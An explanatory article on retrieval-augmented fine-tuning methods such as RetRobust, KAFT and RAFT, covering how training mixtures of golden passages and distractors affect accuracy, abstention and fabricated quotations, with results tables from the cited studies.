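# Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning: training language models when to use and when to ignore retrieved documents

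## Retrieved passages and the model's own memory

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, to answer questions using documents supplied by a search component. The model can draw on these documents or on its own memory, which is whatever earlier training stored in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the model. The search may return the wrong page, and the model's memory may be missing the answer or out of date. Trainers therefore give the model a mixture of questions, some with a helpful passage, some with only unhelpful passages and some with none. They want the model to rely on the retrieved text when it helps and on its own memory when it does not. Much of the early evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion weights, which are small by 2026 standards.

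### How a retrieval-augmented system answers

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the general technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A small neural network called an encoder turned each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The encoder is designed to give similar embeddings to a question and the passages that answer it. The stored embeddings form the passage index.

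When a question arrives, the retriever computes an embedding for it too and picks the k passages whose embeddings match best, called the top-k passages, where k is usually small. Retrievers that compare embeddings are called dense. Older ones rank passages by shared keywords, and hybrids do both, as the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. Many current systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates. The system then pastes the selected passages into the prompt beside the question, and the generator, an ordinary language model, writes the answer. In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, for example, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) indexed 34 IBM technical publications as 4,765 passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gave the generator five passages per question.

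The passages in the prompt are the retrieved context. What the model can recall without any passage in the prompt is its parametric knowledge, or memory for short. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) points out that an operator can update the index without retraining the generator, which is an advantage over memory. But even a system built around retrieval uses memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, while a system that could only copy from its documents would have scored zero.

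*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) provides an example used throughout. In what city is the head office of the hotel company owned by India's Oberoi family? One passage links the family to The Oberoi Group, and another places the group's head office in Delhi. Passages like these, from which a reader can derive the answer, are called golden passages. A third passage, which describes a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta, is a distractor because it is about hotels but doesn't contain the answer. Retrieval succeeds if at least one golden passage reaches the prompt, and otherwise fails.

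### Fine-tuning, LoRA and some confusing names

Supervised fine-tuning further trains an already trained model on examples that pair an input x with a desired output y. It adjusts the weights to increase log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each output token given the input and the tokens before it, summed over all output tokens and all examples. In closed-book fine-tuning, x is only the question, while in retrieval-augmented fine-tuning x also includes passages. Zhang and colleagues compare closed-book fine-tuning to studying without the books for an open-book exam.

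The training objective scores the output regardless of its source. If "Delhi" is in the prompt, the model can lower its error by learning to copy. If the prompt contains only the passage about the Jakarta hotel, the model can improve on that example only by storing the fact in its weights or learning to guess. The choice of x therefore determines which skill an example teaches.

Updating every weight takes a lot of computation and memory, so many of these studies use LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the network computes with W₀ + BA. The shared inner dimension of B and A, called the rank, determines how many values are trained. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Bhushan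 and colleagues used ranks of 16 and 32.

Some of the methods rely on such a small addition holding a new domain's facts, and it is an open question whether it can. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA additions to memorise random tokens. On a very small model, the additions stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, against 3.95 for full fine-tuning. The gap per weight is modest, but LoRA trains far fewer weights, so it stores much less in total. Additions to the model's attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, stored about a third less than equally large additions to the layers in between.

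From here on, RAFT means Retrieval Augmented Fine Tuning, the method of Zhang and colleagues at Berkeley, which leaves the golden passage out of some training examples. It is unrelated to *RAFT* (2023), or Reward rAnked FineTuning, which uses a reward function to tune generative models towards human preferences. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses "RAFT" for a class of methods that train on noisy retrieval, including RetRobust, RAAT and ChatQA. Those methods keep their own names here.

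The name PA-RAG is more confusing, because two methods that train generators for retrieval share it. Bhushan and colleagues, at IBM Research, use it for Paraphrase Augmentation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation, which is supervised fine-tuning with several differently worded answers to each question. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), at East China Normal University, Baidu and Peking University, use it in *PA-RAG* for a preference alignment method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The first is called paraphrase PA-RAG below, and the second preference PA-RAG.

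### Marking the answers

Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer equals the reference answer, so it suits models that reply in a few words. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) shows that it works badly for models that answer at greater length. If the reference is "London, England", for example, a full sentence that places the band One Direction in London, England scores zero.

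Token recall avoids this problem by measuring the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the reply. But it can be too lenient, since a reply naming both Delhi and Mumbai gets full marks when the reference answer is Delhi. A third option is to have another language model judge the reply, given the question and the reference answer. Adlakha and colleagues compared all three methods with human judgement on 1,200 replies. Exact match accepted only 22% of the replies that people had judged correct. Token recall averaged 0.85 on those replies and 0.23 on the wrong ones, while GPT-4's grades averaged 0.89 and 0.13.

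Model graders disagree with each other, though. Bhushan and colleagues ran two on the same replies, and for one method on one subset of questions, the graders gave scores of 71.9% and 79.5%. That gap is larger than many of the improvements reported in this field. The names of measures can also mislead. Wu and colleagues call their measure exact match, but it accepts any reply that contains the short reference answer, so it is far more lenient than the older exact-match test.

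### One question, eight cases

We say a model knows an answer if it gives it correctly with no passage in the prompt. The Oberoi question then has eight cases. The false passage, which is hypothetical, puts the head office in Mumbai.

| Prompt contains | Model knows the answer | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Golden passages | Delhi | Delhi, read from the passages |
| Only distractors | Delhi, from memory (disputed if the user wants documented answers only) | Decline |
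| No passage | Delhi, from memory | Decline |
| A false passage | Disputed: Delhi, Mumbai, or both with their sources | Decline if the passage looks doubtful; otherwise the model will probably repeat Mumbai |

Answering from memory when the context does not help is called fallback, and declining to answer is called abstention. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model should answer correctly if the context and its memory together suffice, and otherwise abstain. Most of the table follows from this principle.

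These cases differ widely in frequency. Sun and colleagues sorted 3,610 questions from Natural Questions for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, with three retrieved passages each. Only the passages held the answer for 59% of the questions, neither source did for 34%, and both did for 6%. Only the model's memory held it for about 1%, or 40 questions. On the trivia set TriviaQA, that last share was 15% for the newer Llama-3-8B. Falling back on the model's memory can therefore help with few questions unless that memory already covers a good deal or the fine-tuning itself puts the facts into the weights, as RAFT and paraphrase PA-RAG try to do for a fixed collection of documents.

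When all the retrieved passages are distractors, a model's behavior depends heavily on its instructions. In one experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the prompt told the model to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, it abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages, and necessarily a different instruction, it answered 83.7% correctly. A retrieval miss had the same effect on a smaller scale. Asked for Colin Kaepernick's team, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but reported insufficient information with them. Without that restriction in the prompt, the loss can be slight. In *Parameters vs. Context* (2026), irrelevant passages lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 64.45% to 62.21% on one question set. Strict abstention also gives up correct answers, since Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35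 to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient.

People disagree most about what a model should do with a false passage. This is one form of knowledge conflict, in which context and memory support different answers. Some want the model to follow the document, because someone asking what a contract or a company manual says wants its contents, right or wrong. *When Context Misleads* (2026) therefore tests the same false passages under two instructions, one to answer strictly from the context and one to put the true answer first. Others want the model to rely on its memory when that memory is good, which models rarely do without training for it. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) gave two models false contexts for questions they had answered correctly unaided, and the models kept the right answer only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time. A third group prefers that the model abstain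 or report what both sources say. The prompts in *FutureBench* (2026) let the model use the context, use its own knowledge, or reply that the answer has no support.

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed choice among these can be right everywhere. Score +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and let π be the share of contexts that are right. A method whose rule ignores π then scores

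S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

which plots as a straight line: as π rises from 0 to 1, the score moves steadily from S(0), earned when every context is wrong, to S(1), earned when every context is right. A method scoring 0.70 on right contexts and −0.60 on wrong ones, roughly what context-following methods achieved in their tests, does worse than total silence once fewer than 46% of contexts are right. Memory is no safe refuge either: the stronger of their two models, asked without context, was wrong about as often as it was right. So the dispute turns largely on a fact about the deployment, namely how often its passages are false.

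Misinformation may be rare in ordinary web search results. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts examine Google results for 458 queries and found misinformation in five. Outdated pages accounted for 62 and conflicting opinions for 115. They had picked queries likely to produce conflicts, so these are not natural frequencies, but that makes the low count for misinformation more striking. For most real conflicts, then, the useful skill is to prefer the newer source or lay out the disagreement, while benchmarks built on invented false passages test a narrower skill.

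### Overall accuracy as a weighted average

Let r be the retrieval success rate, the share of questions for which at least one golden passage reaches the prompt. Then

overall accuracy = r × (accuracy after retrieval success) + (1 − r) × (accuracy after retrieval failure).

Wu and colleagues use the law of total probability to write the chance of a correct answer as a sum over all the document sets the retriever might return, each weighted by its probability. Grouping the sets by whether they include a golden passage gives the two terms.

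Bhushan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 425 questions about an IBM manual that appeared after the model's training, and their results illustrate the identity. The untuned model scored 93.4% when retrieval succeeded, 61.1% when it failed and 80.7% overall, which implies an r of about 0.61. After RAFT training, the scores were 87.2%, 76.0% and 82.8%. The improvement after failed retrieval added about 5.9 points to the overall score (14.9 × 0.39), and the decline after successful retrieval subtracted about 3.8 (6.2 × 0.61), leaving a net gain of two points, or about nine questions.

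Which model scores higher also depends on the retriever. With these accuracies, the two models break even at r = 0.71. At r = 0.9 the untuned model would score 90.2% and the RAFT model 86.1%, so the training would make a system with a good retriever worse. The calculation is rough because it assumes that both accuracies stay the same as retrieval improves, and because Bhushan and colleagues count a retrieval as successful if any passage comes from the document the question is based on, even if that passage lacks the answer.

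The two terms can move in opposite directions because the same weights handle both situations. Training that strengthens recall, or the habit of disregarding passages, can weaken reading, and vice versa. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) covers Qwen3 models of several sizes and four subject areas. In its experiments, more subject-matter context during fine-tuning raised accuracy when the test prompt held supporting context, but generally lowered it when context was absent or contradicted the right answer.

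Distractors can make a model fine-tuned closed-book miss questions it could answer from memory. Without passages, Bhushan and colleagues' closed-book model scored 84.1% on the questions where retrieval would have succeeded and 83.8% on the rest. The scores were similar, as expected, because the model never saw the retriever's output. When given the passages, it scored 86.8% on the first group and 71.9% on the second.

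The identity does not require such a trade, and on the same questions paraphrase PA-RAG raised both terms above the untuned model's. But a single overall score does not show whether a trade took place, and a test that always supplies a golden passage sets r to 1 and never measures the second term.

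## Which passages go into the training mixture

Building a training mixture means choosing which passages, if any, go in each prompt and which answer to train toward. The prompts usually contain some mix of golden passages, distractors on the question's topic, random passages, and passages altered to imply a different answer, and some contain no passage at all. The proportions largely determine whether the model improves when retrieval succeeds, when it fails, or in both cases.

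### Training on one ingredient at a time

The simplest way to find out what one kind of context teaches a model is to train on that kind alone. *Context Matters* (Schumacher, Haji and colleagues, 2024; a later version is called RASTeR) did this with questions about dated events, such as which country signed a treaty in 1985 to halt the spread of nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 wrote a golden passage for each question. The researchers then copied each passage, replaced the dates in the copy with random ones, and added irrelevant passages. They fine-tuned small models from 2023 and 2024 on each kind of context separately and on a mixture of them all. The table gives the percentage of 7,500 test questions for which Llama-3-8B's reply contained the correct answer.

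| Trained on | Tested with no passage | Tested with golden passage | Tested with altered dates | Tested with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned) | 18.9 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 16.0 |
| No passages | 22.6 | 32.6 | 28.5 | 10.1 |
| Golden passages | 21.6 | 80.7 | 72.5 | 1.3 |
| Altered dates | 21.1 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 1.5 |
| Irrelevant passages | 23.9 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Mixture | 24.0 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 23.0 |

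Training on golden passages raised the model's score from 64.4% to 80.7% when the prompt included a golden passage. With an irrelevant passage, though, the same model scored 1.3%, compared with 21.6% when the prompt had no passage. Every training prompt had contained the answer, so training never rewarded the model for checking whether a passage was relevant to the question.

Training on irrelevant passages alone taught the opposite habit of ignoring passages even when they contained the answer. The model then scored between 19.5% and 24.0% whatever the prompt contained, and its score with a golden passage dropped from 64.4% to 19.5%. Mistral-7B fell almost as far, from 64.0% to 22.2%, while Gemma-7B fell less, from 76.6% to 55.2%. With mixed training, Llama-3-8B avoided both failures and scored within about a point of the best specialised model in every column.

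Training without passages had the least predictable effect. It halved Llama-3-8B's score when tested with golden passages but raised Mistral-7B's slightly, from 64.0% to 67.8%. Llama-3-8B's score without passages, which relies on memory, rose by less than four points, probably because the test questions covered different facts from the training questions.

Altering the dates while keeping the original answer as the target had almost no downside, and it taught the model to pick out an answer from a passage with mistakes around it. The model scored 79.7% on such passages, compared with 72.5% for the model trained on clean golden passages.

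The golden and irrelevant passages in the mixture were easy to tell apart because they looked nothing alike. For example, a question about the college that Tom Heinsohn led to a basketball title came with a passage about a governor of Maine. Even so, the model trained on golden passages answered "Fordham", while the model trained on the mixture correctly answered "Holy Cross". Schumacher and colleagues suspect that the wrong answer came from the model's memory, since Heinsohn's high-school coach had played for Fordham. If so, the irrelevant passage disrupted the model's recall but did not supply the wrong answer.

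### Distractors that mislead

Real retrievers seldom return a governor of Maine for a basketball question. Their mistakes are usually on the right topic, and some of them mislead models much more than others. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how much. They told a model to answer from a passage p and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer to the question q. The distracting effect is then

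DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A value near 1 means that the model almost always gives an answer that the passage cannot support. Besides collecting distractors from retrievers, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds:

- A related-topic passage covers something close to the question. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it gives his son's.
- A hypothetical passage answers the question for a different situation, such as how ancient Romans marked a fifth anniversary when the question is about the traditional gift.
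- A negation passage mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, for example by calling it a common misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings.
- A modal passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, such as one way in which the Pyramids may have been built.

Of the written kinds, modal passages distracted Llama-3.1-8B most on average and related-topic passages least. Real retrieval errors were even more distracting. The top-ranked wrong passage from a retriever with a reranker was the most distracting one for more questions than a passage from any other source, although another method produced a more distracting passage for about 48% of questions. Adding the reranker consistently made the highest-ranked wrong passages more distracting, since a wrong passage that two models rank highly is also likely to mislead the generator. A better retriever therefore raises the retrieval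 success rate r but also makes the remaining distractors harder.

Hard distractors also lower accuracy when the golden passage is present. When Amiraz and colleagues placed one passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 next to the golden passage, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points across seven models. Llama-3.3-70B dropped from 81.1% to 75.2%, so size gave only partial protection. Asked which film features the song "On the Road Again", Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The golden passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, but the distractor described a mistaken belief that the song came from *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

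The same researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results. In the "hard" set, half the prompts combined one golden passage with the four most distracting passages available, and the other half contained five distractors. When the test prompt held no golden passage, accuracy on Natural Questions was 12.8% for the untuned model, 21.0% after training on search results and 32.0% after training on the hard set. When a golden passage was present, the figures were 56.7%, 62.4% and 59.8%. Compared with training on search results, training on the hard set raised accuracy by 11 points when retrieval failed and lowered it by 2.6 points when retrieval succeeded.

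Some of that gain may come from how often the training examples included a golden passage. The reported accuracies imply that ordinary search found one for roughly 70% of the test questions, compared with 50% in the hard set. If the training questions were similar, the hard set also gave the model more practice at answering without a golden passage, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of harder passages.

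### RetRobust

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, set two requirements: a relevant passage should improve a model's answers, and an irrelevant one should not make them worse. They reasoned that models handle noisy passages badly because ordinary training never includes any, and that a small amount of practice might be enough. Their method, RetRobust, works as follows for questions that need a single fact:

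1. Take question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and drop those that a much larger model, the 175-billion-weight code-davinci-002, cannot answer correctly. Keep 1,000.
2. Search Google for Wikipedia pages on each question.
3. Choose one of three passages with equal probability: the top-ranked result, the lowest-ranked result returned (ninth on average), or the top result for a different question, which serves as a random passage.
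4. Put the passage before the question, with the correct answer as the target.
5. Fine-tune Llama-2-13B on the result for five epochs, or passes through the data, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. This took no more than three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

Two further training sets, with 500 questions from 2WikiMQA and 414 from StrategyQA, covered questions that need several steps. The larger model first broke each question into smaller ones, and each step received its own passage. StrategyQA questions also need some common sense, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger can deadlift an adult black rhinoceros.

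The equal split among the three passage types does not set the golden fraction P at one third, because the top result sometimes lacks the answer and the ninth sometimes has it. Yoran and colleagues' finished model scored 37.9% on Natural Questions when given low-ranked passages, 3.8 points higher than a closed-book fine-tuned model given no passages. Many of the low-ranked passages were evidently of some use.

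The table shows RetRobust's lead in points over two other models, averaged over the three datasets. One was fine-tuned on the same questions without passages, and the other was fine-tuned with only top-ranked passages.

| Passage at test time | Lead over training with no passages | Lead over training on top-ranked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random | 2.4 | 3.2 |

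The noisy passages in the mixture made a clear difference only when the test passage was random. With 500 test questions per dataset, a lead of 0.2 points is about one question, and on Natural Questions alone the model trained on top-ranked passages was slightly ahead when tested on them, by 46.3% to 45.7%. So training with noise had almost no effect on accuracy when the search worked well. It also met the second requirement, since with random passages RetRobust scored 33.8% on Natural Questions, practically level with the closed-book model's 34.1% without passages.

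Using a larger model did not make up for the lack of this training. Llama-2-70B, given worked examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning, reached at most 42.4% on Natural Questions with top-ranked passages, 3.3 points below the fine-tuned 13B model. The untuned 13B model scored 28.2% on random passages when its worked examples had no passages, but only 17.2% when they all came with top-ranked passages. A few examples with only good passages seem to encourage the same overreliance on retrieved text as a training set full of good passages.

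Yoran and colleagues also examined how bad passages cause errors. They read 40 cases in each of six settings, all questions that the untuned Llama-2-13B answered correctly without a passage but wrongly with a low-ranked or random one. In 73% of the cases, the passage had led to a real error. The rest were mostly acceptable answers that the automatic marking had rejected or questions for which the model's reasoning had been wrong even without the passage. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the low-ranked cases but only 37% of the random ones. A same-topic distractor usually contains a plausible wrong name to copy. For instance, the model wrongly answered who plays Jason on *General Hospital* when it was given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for another role. A random passage usually contains no such name but still disrupts recall, as it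 seems to have done in the Heinsohn example, so there is good reason to train on both.

The first step of the recipe discards hard questions because training can reward guessing when neither the prompt nor the model's memory supports the target, as with the Jakarta hotel passage earlier. Yoran and colleagues removed such questions to avoid training their model to hallucinate, or make up answers. They acknowledge that the filter is imperfect. A model with 175 billion weights can answer many questions that one with 13 billion cannot, so some of the remaining examples still reward guessing.

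### KAFT and the model's own answers

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), that avoids this problem by changing the target. When the passage is unhelpful, the target is whatever the model answered without a passage, right or wrong, so the model never has to produce a fact it doesn't have.

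KAFT has two goals. Controllability means that the model follows a passage that implies an answer, even if its memory disagrees. Robustness means that an irrelevant passage leaves the model's answer unchanged. If M is the original model, M′ the fine-tuned one, c the context, q the question and a the answer that the context implies, the goals are

M′(c + q) = a when c implies an answer, and

M′(c + q) = M(q) when it does not.

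The training data contains four types of context. For golden passages, the target is the correct answer, and for altered passages, it is the altered answer. For irrelevant passages and empty contexts, the target is M(q), the model's answer to the question alone. The model also learns to add a short note on whether its answer came from the context, so users can roughly check its judgement.

Li and colleagues created the altered passages by prompting another language model to invent a plausible wrong answer, which they then substituted throughout the passage. In one example, the original passage reports that Warsaw Pact ministers met in Hungary in 1991 to disband the alliance. The altered passage puts the meeting in Russia, and the target answer is Russia. KAFT therefore trains the model to follow a changed document. Schumacher and colleagues altered dates but kept the target the same, which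 trains the model to tolerate errors in a document.

The training set was far larger than RetRobust's. According to the version published in 2023, it held 207,217 examples with relevant contexts and 245,621 with irrelevant ones, drawn from four public question sets. The irrelevant passages included random ones and same-topic distractors. The models were Google's T5, with 3 and 11 billion weights, and PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion.

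KAFT made the largest PaLM model 24 times as controllable as ordinary fine-tuning did, which always uses the correct answer as the target and includes no altered passages. It also made the model 6 times as robust as ordinary fine-tuning did and 1.6 times as robust as the untuned model, while accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. These ratios are so large partly because the baselines did poorly. The robustness test is also lenient, because it counts any reply that takes fewer than half its words from the irrelevant passage, even if the reply is wrong.

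Controllability fell severely when Li and colleagues used fewer altered passages, and robustness fell severely when they used fewer irrelevant ones. Training only on golden passages produced the least robust models, consistent with the 1.3% in the first table. The models memorized almost none of the false facts. Without passages, the largest PaLM model gave the altered answer to 0.7% of the affected training questions, compared with 0.6% before training.

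Their most awkward finding for other methods is that a model follows retrieved passages less often when more of the golden passages in its training set fail to support the answers. TriviaQA's passages come from a search engine, and many contain the right words without implying the answer. The researchers checked a sample by hand to estimate how many supposedly relevant passages had this fault, and compared the controllability of PaLM 62B, meaning how often it followed an altered passage, under several training sets. Controllability was 15% with 63% faulty passages, 20% with 35%, and 33% with 5%. Leaving out TriviaQA entirely raised it to 52%, even though that training set contained no altered passages. A correct answer paired with a passage that doesn't support it rewards the model for disregarding the passage.

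RetRobust deliberately pairs low-ranked and random passages with the correct answer, and RAFT also keeps the correct answer as the target when it withholds the golden passage. Yoran and colleagues did not test their models on false passages, so it is unclear whether this training made RetRobust less likely to follow a document that contradicts its memory. KAFT's way around this problem requires a new dataset for every model and teaches the model to repeat its own mistakes when retrieval fails.

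### Close matches and copying

KAFT's four context types leave out some situations that occur in practice. By September 2026, *Parameters vs. Context* also tested contexts that contradict themselves and contexts that mix useful passages with distractors. In the mixed case, the model has to compare passages within a single prompt, which it can't practise if everything in each training prompt is equally relevant.

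*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) examined this for a related kind of training, in which the context consists of solved examples instead of documents. A model learning to translate, for instance, sees up to five sentences with their translations before the sentence it must translate. The researchers trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights using randomly chosen examples, the examples most similar to the target, or a deliberate mixture. They compared the results over 32 combinations of model, language and test set, as well as on database queries and turning requests in several languages into structured commands.

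Models trained on random examples hardly benefited when the test prompt included a near-copy of the target, and in that case they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. Models trained only on similar examples made good use of close matches but were weaker in most settings when there were none. They also learned to copy, which Malu and colleagues measured by shuffling the answers among the examples in a prompt, so that each was paired with the wrong input, and checking whether the model reproduced an answer unrelated to its task. Copying declined during the other two kinds of training but stayed higher, or rose mildly, with similar examples. The researchers treat the measure as a stress test because no deployed system would receive such prompts.

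To fix this, they mix random and similar examples both across prompts and within them. A fraction 1 − p of the training prompts contain only random examples, p/2 contain only similar ones, and p/2 contain one similar example among random ones. Some prompts also include a paraphrase of the target with its correct answer. The models did well across the whole range of similarity, and results changed little as p varied between 0.1 and 0.5. Accuracy was lower without the paraphrases when close matches were available, and lower without the similar examples at medium similarity.

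Database queries were an exception. Training on similar examples did no harm there when close matches were missing, because the pool of examples was so small that the "most similar" ones were often unrelated. A retriever searching a small collection may likewise return distractors without any being added, but one searching a large collection full of near-duplicates may not. The comparison with translation is limited, because copying another sentence's translation is always a mistake, but a reader should copy the answer from a golden passage. With retrieved documents, the danger is copying from distractors.

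## How RAFT trains on good and bad retrieval

RAFT prepares a model to answer questions about one known collection of documents, such as a company's manuals or the reference pages of a software library. Like RetRobust, it mixes helpful and unhelpful passages, but it trains the model to write a short argument that quotes the documents, whereas RetRobust trains mainly on the correct answer alone. RAFT also leaves the golden passage out of some prompts so that the model has to memorize part of the collection.

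### The recipe

Zhang and colleagues build each training example in four steps:

1. Take a question Q, its golden passage D* and its correct answer.
2. Give GPT-4 the question, the context and the correct answer, and have it write the target A*. The target explains step by step how the answer follows, copies the relevant sentences word for word between two markers that show where a quotation begins and ends, and finishes with the short answer.
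3. Add four distractors.
4. For a fixed share of the questions, replace the golden passage with another distractor and leave the target as it was.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does the rest. With P as the golden fraction, the data has two formats:

P of the questions: Q + D* + D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ → A*

1 − P of the questions: Q + D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅ → A*

This section calls these golden prompts and distractor-only prompts. The fifth distractor in the distractor-only prompt follows the first version of *RAFT*, from 15 March 2024, in which both formats hold the same number of passages. The formulas in the revised version, from 5 June, give the distractor-only prompt one passage fewer, although the text beside them still fits the earlier count. A model trained on prompts that followed the June formulas literally could learn to tell whether the golden passage was present by counting the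 passages.

Suppose there are 1,000 training questions and P is 80%. Then 800 questions get golden prompts and 200 get distractor-only prompts. At five passages per prompt and one golden passage per question, the 5,000 passages include 800 golden ones and 4,200 distractors, so 84% of what the model reads is useless even at this fairly high P. The Oberoi question from earlier needs two golden passages, and it would look like this in each format:

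| | Golden prompt (800 questions) | Distractor-only prompt (200 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | The family's link to The Oberoi Group; the group's head office in Delhi; distractors such as the Jakarta hotel | Only distractors, such as the Jakarta hotel |
| Target | Quote the two golden passages, reason from them, answer "Delhi" | The same text, quotations included |
| Where the model can find the quoted words | In the prompt | Only in its weights |

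Each question keeps the same format throughout training, so the model practises only answering from documents on the 800 questions and only answering from memory on the other 200. Paraphrase PA-RAG, covered in the next section, uses every question in both formats.

The model does not get much recall practice on any single fact. In an interview about *RAFT* on a Microsoft blog, Tianjun Zhang and Shishir Patil said they used a learning rate of 0.00002 and one pass through the data, so the model is trained on each of the 200 distractor-only examples once. Several questions can draw on the same passage, though. The sample command for the released *RAFT* program generates five questions per passage, so at P = 80% about two passages in three would have at least one question in the distractor-only group.

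### Quoting a passage the model cannot see

The distractor-only format trains the model to quote a passage that is not in the prompt. For the Oberoi question, the target presents the sentence about Delhi as a quotation from a document, but the prompt contains nothing about the Oberoi family.

The training objective makes this more than a cosmetic flaw. If the quotations come first, the log-probability of the target given the prompt x splits into two parts:

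log P(A* | x) = log P(quotations | x) + log P(conclusion | x, quotations)

The quotation just before the final answer already contains the word "Delhi", so the model can copy it, which makes the final answer easy in both formats. In a distractor-only prompt, nearly all the pressure to recall the fact therefore falls on the quotation. The model learns the fact by learning to recite the source sentence, and it also learns to present the recitation as something it has just read.

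Zhang and colleagues say the purpose of these prompts is "compelling the model to memorize answers" instead of taking them from the context. They don't discuss the quotations, and they measure only whether the final answer is right, so their results can't show how often a RAFT model quotes words that no passage contains.

The released code does not handle the problem either. The documentation for Berkeley's *RAFT* program describes an option for setting P but no separate target for prompts without the golden passage. *Raft dataset*, a version of the program from LlamaIndex, which makes software that connects language models to documents, shows the order of operations. For each question, the code collects the golden passage and some random passages from the same file. It then randomly decides whether to swap the golden passage for another random one. Either way, it then has GPT-4 write the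 target from the golden passage.

Many users of these tools may never run into the problem, because the default settings switch off the distractor-only format. In the LlamaIndex code, P defaults to 1.0, and the function that runs the whole process has no option to change it. The same function subtracts one from the number of distractors, so the default of three produces two. The sample command for the Berkeley program also sets P to 1.0. A model trained with these settings isn't taught to quote documents it wasn't shown, but it also gets no practice at recall, which is half of RAFT's purpose.

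With P below 1, the trained model's behaviour will probably depend on what it has memorised. If it has memorised the Delhi sentence, it may quote it accurately from a document the user was never shown. If it hasn't, the same training encourages it to make up a plausible sentence and mark it as a quotation. That is worse than an ordinary wrong answer, since readers have more reason to trust a quotation. Because quotations are marked, a simple program can catch the fault by searching the prompt for each one and flagging any it can't find.

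Some later versions of the recipe change the target. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained small models to answer questions about financial rulebooks, with P at 70% and four passages in every prompt. They told GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the targets, to use only the supplied documents and to say when these did not answer the question. Their distractor-only prompts therefore teach the model to abstain, while Berkeley's teach it to recall the answer. Deußer and colleagues describe the original RAFT as though it also taught the model not to invent missing evidence, but it keeps the same target when the evidence is missing, which teaches the opposite. The formulas in the two papers look almost the same, so a reader can tell what a "RAFT" model has learned only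 by checking how its trainers wrote the targets.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) has a milder form of the same mismatch. Its RAFT variant puts the top four search results in each training prompt, as at test time, but the target is an explanation prepared beforehand, regardless of what the search returned. The paper acknowledges that the supervision is not matched to the context. The model may therefore learn to write explanations unrelated to the passages it sees.

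### The main results

Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, with five question sets. PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about medical research. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, like the Oberoi question. The other three sets require a working call to software listed in the Hugging Face, Torch Hub or TensorFlow Hub catalogue. The table gives scores in percent. Its last row comes from a separate test in which the target was the short answer without the reasoning.

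| | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 71.60 | 41.5 | 29.08 | 60.21 | 65.59 |
| Llama-2-7B, untuned | 56.5 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, untuned, with retrieval | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.43 | 8.60 | 43.06 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning | 59.7 | 6.38 | 61.06 | 84.94 | 86.56 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning, with retrieval | 71.6 | 4.41 | 42.59 | 82.80 | 60.29 |
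| RAFT | 73.30 | 35.28 | 74.00 | 84.95 | 86.86 |
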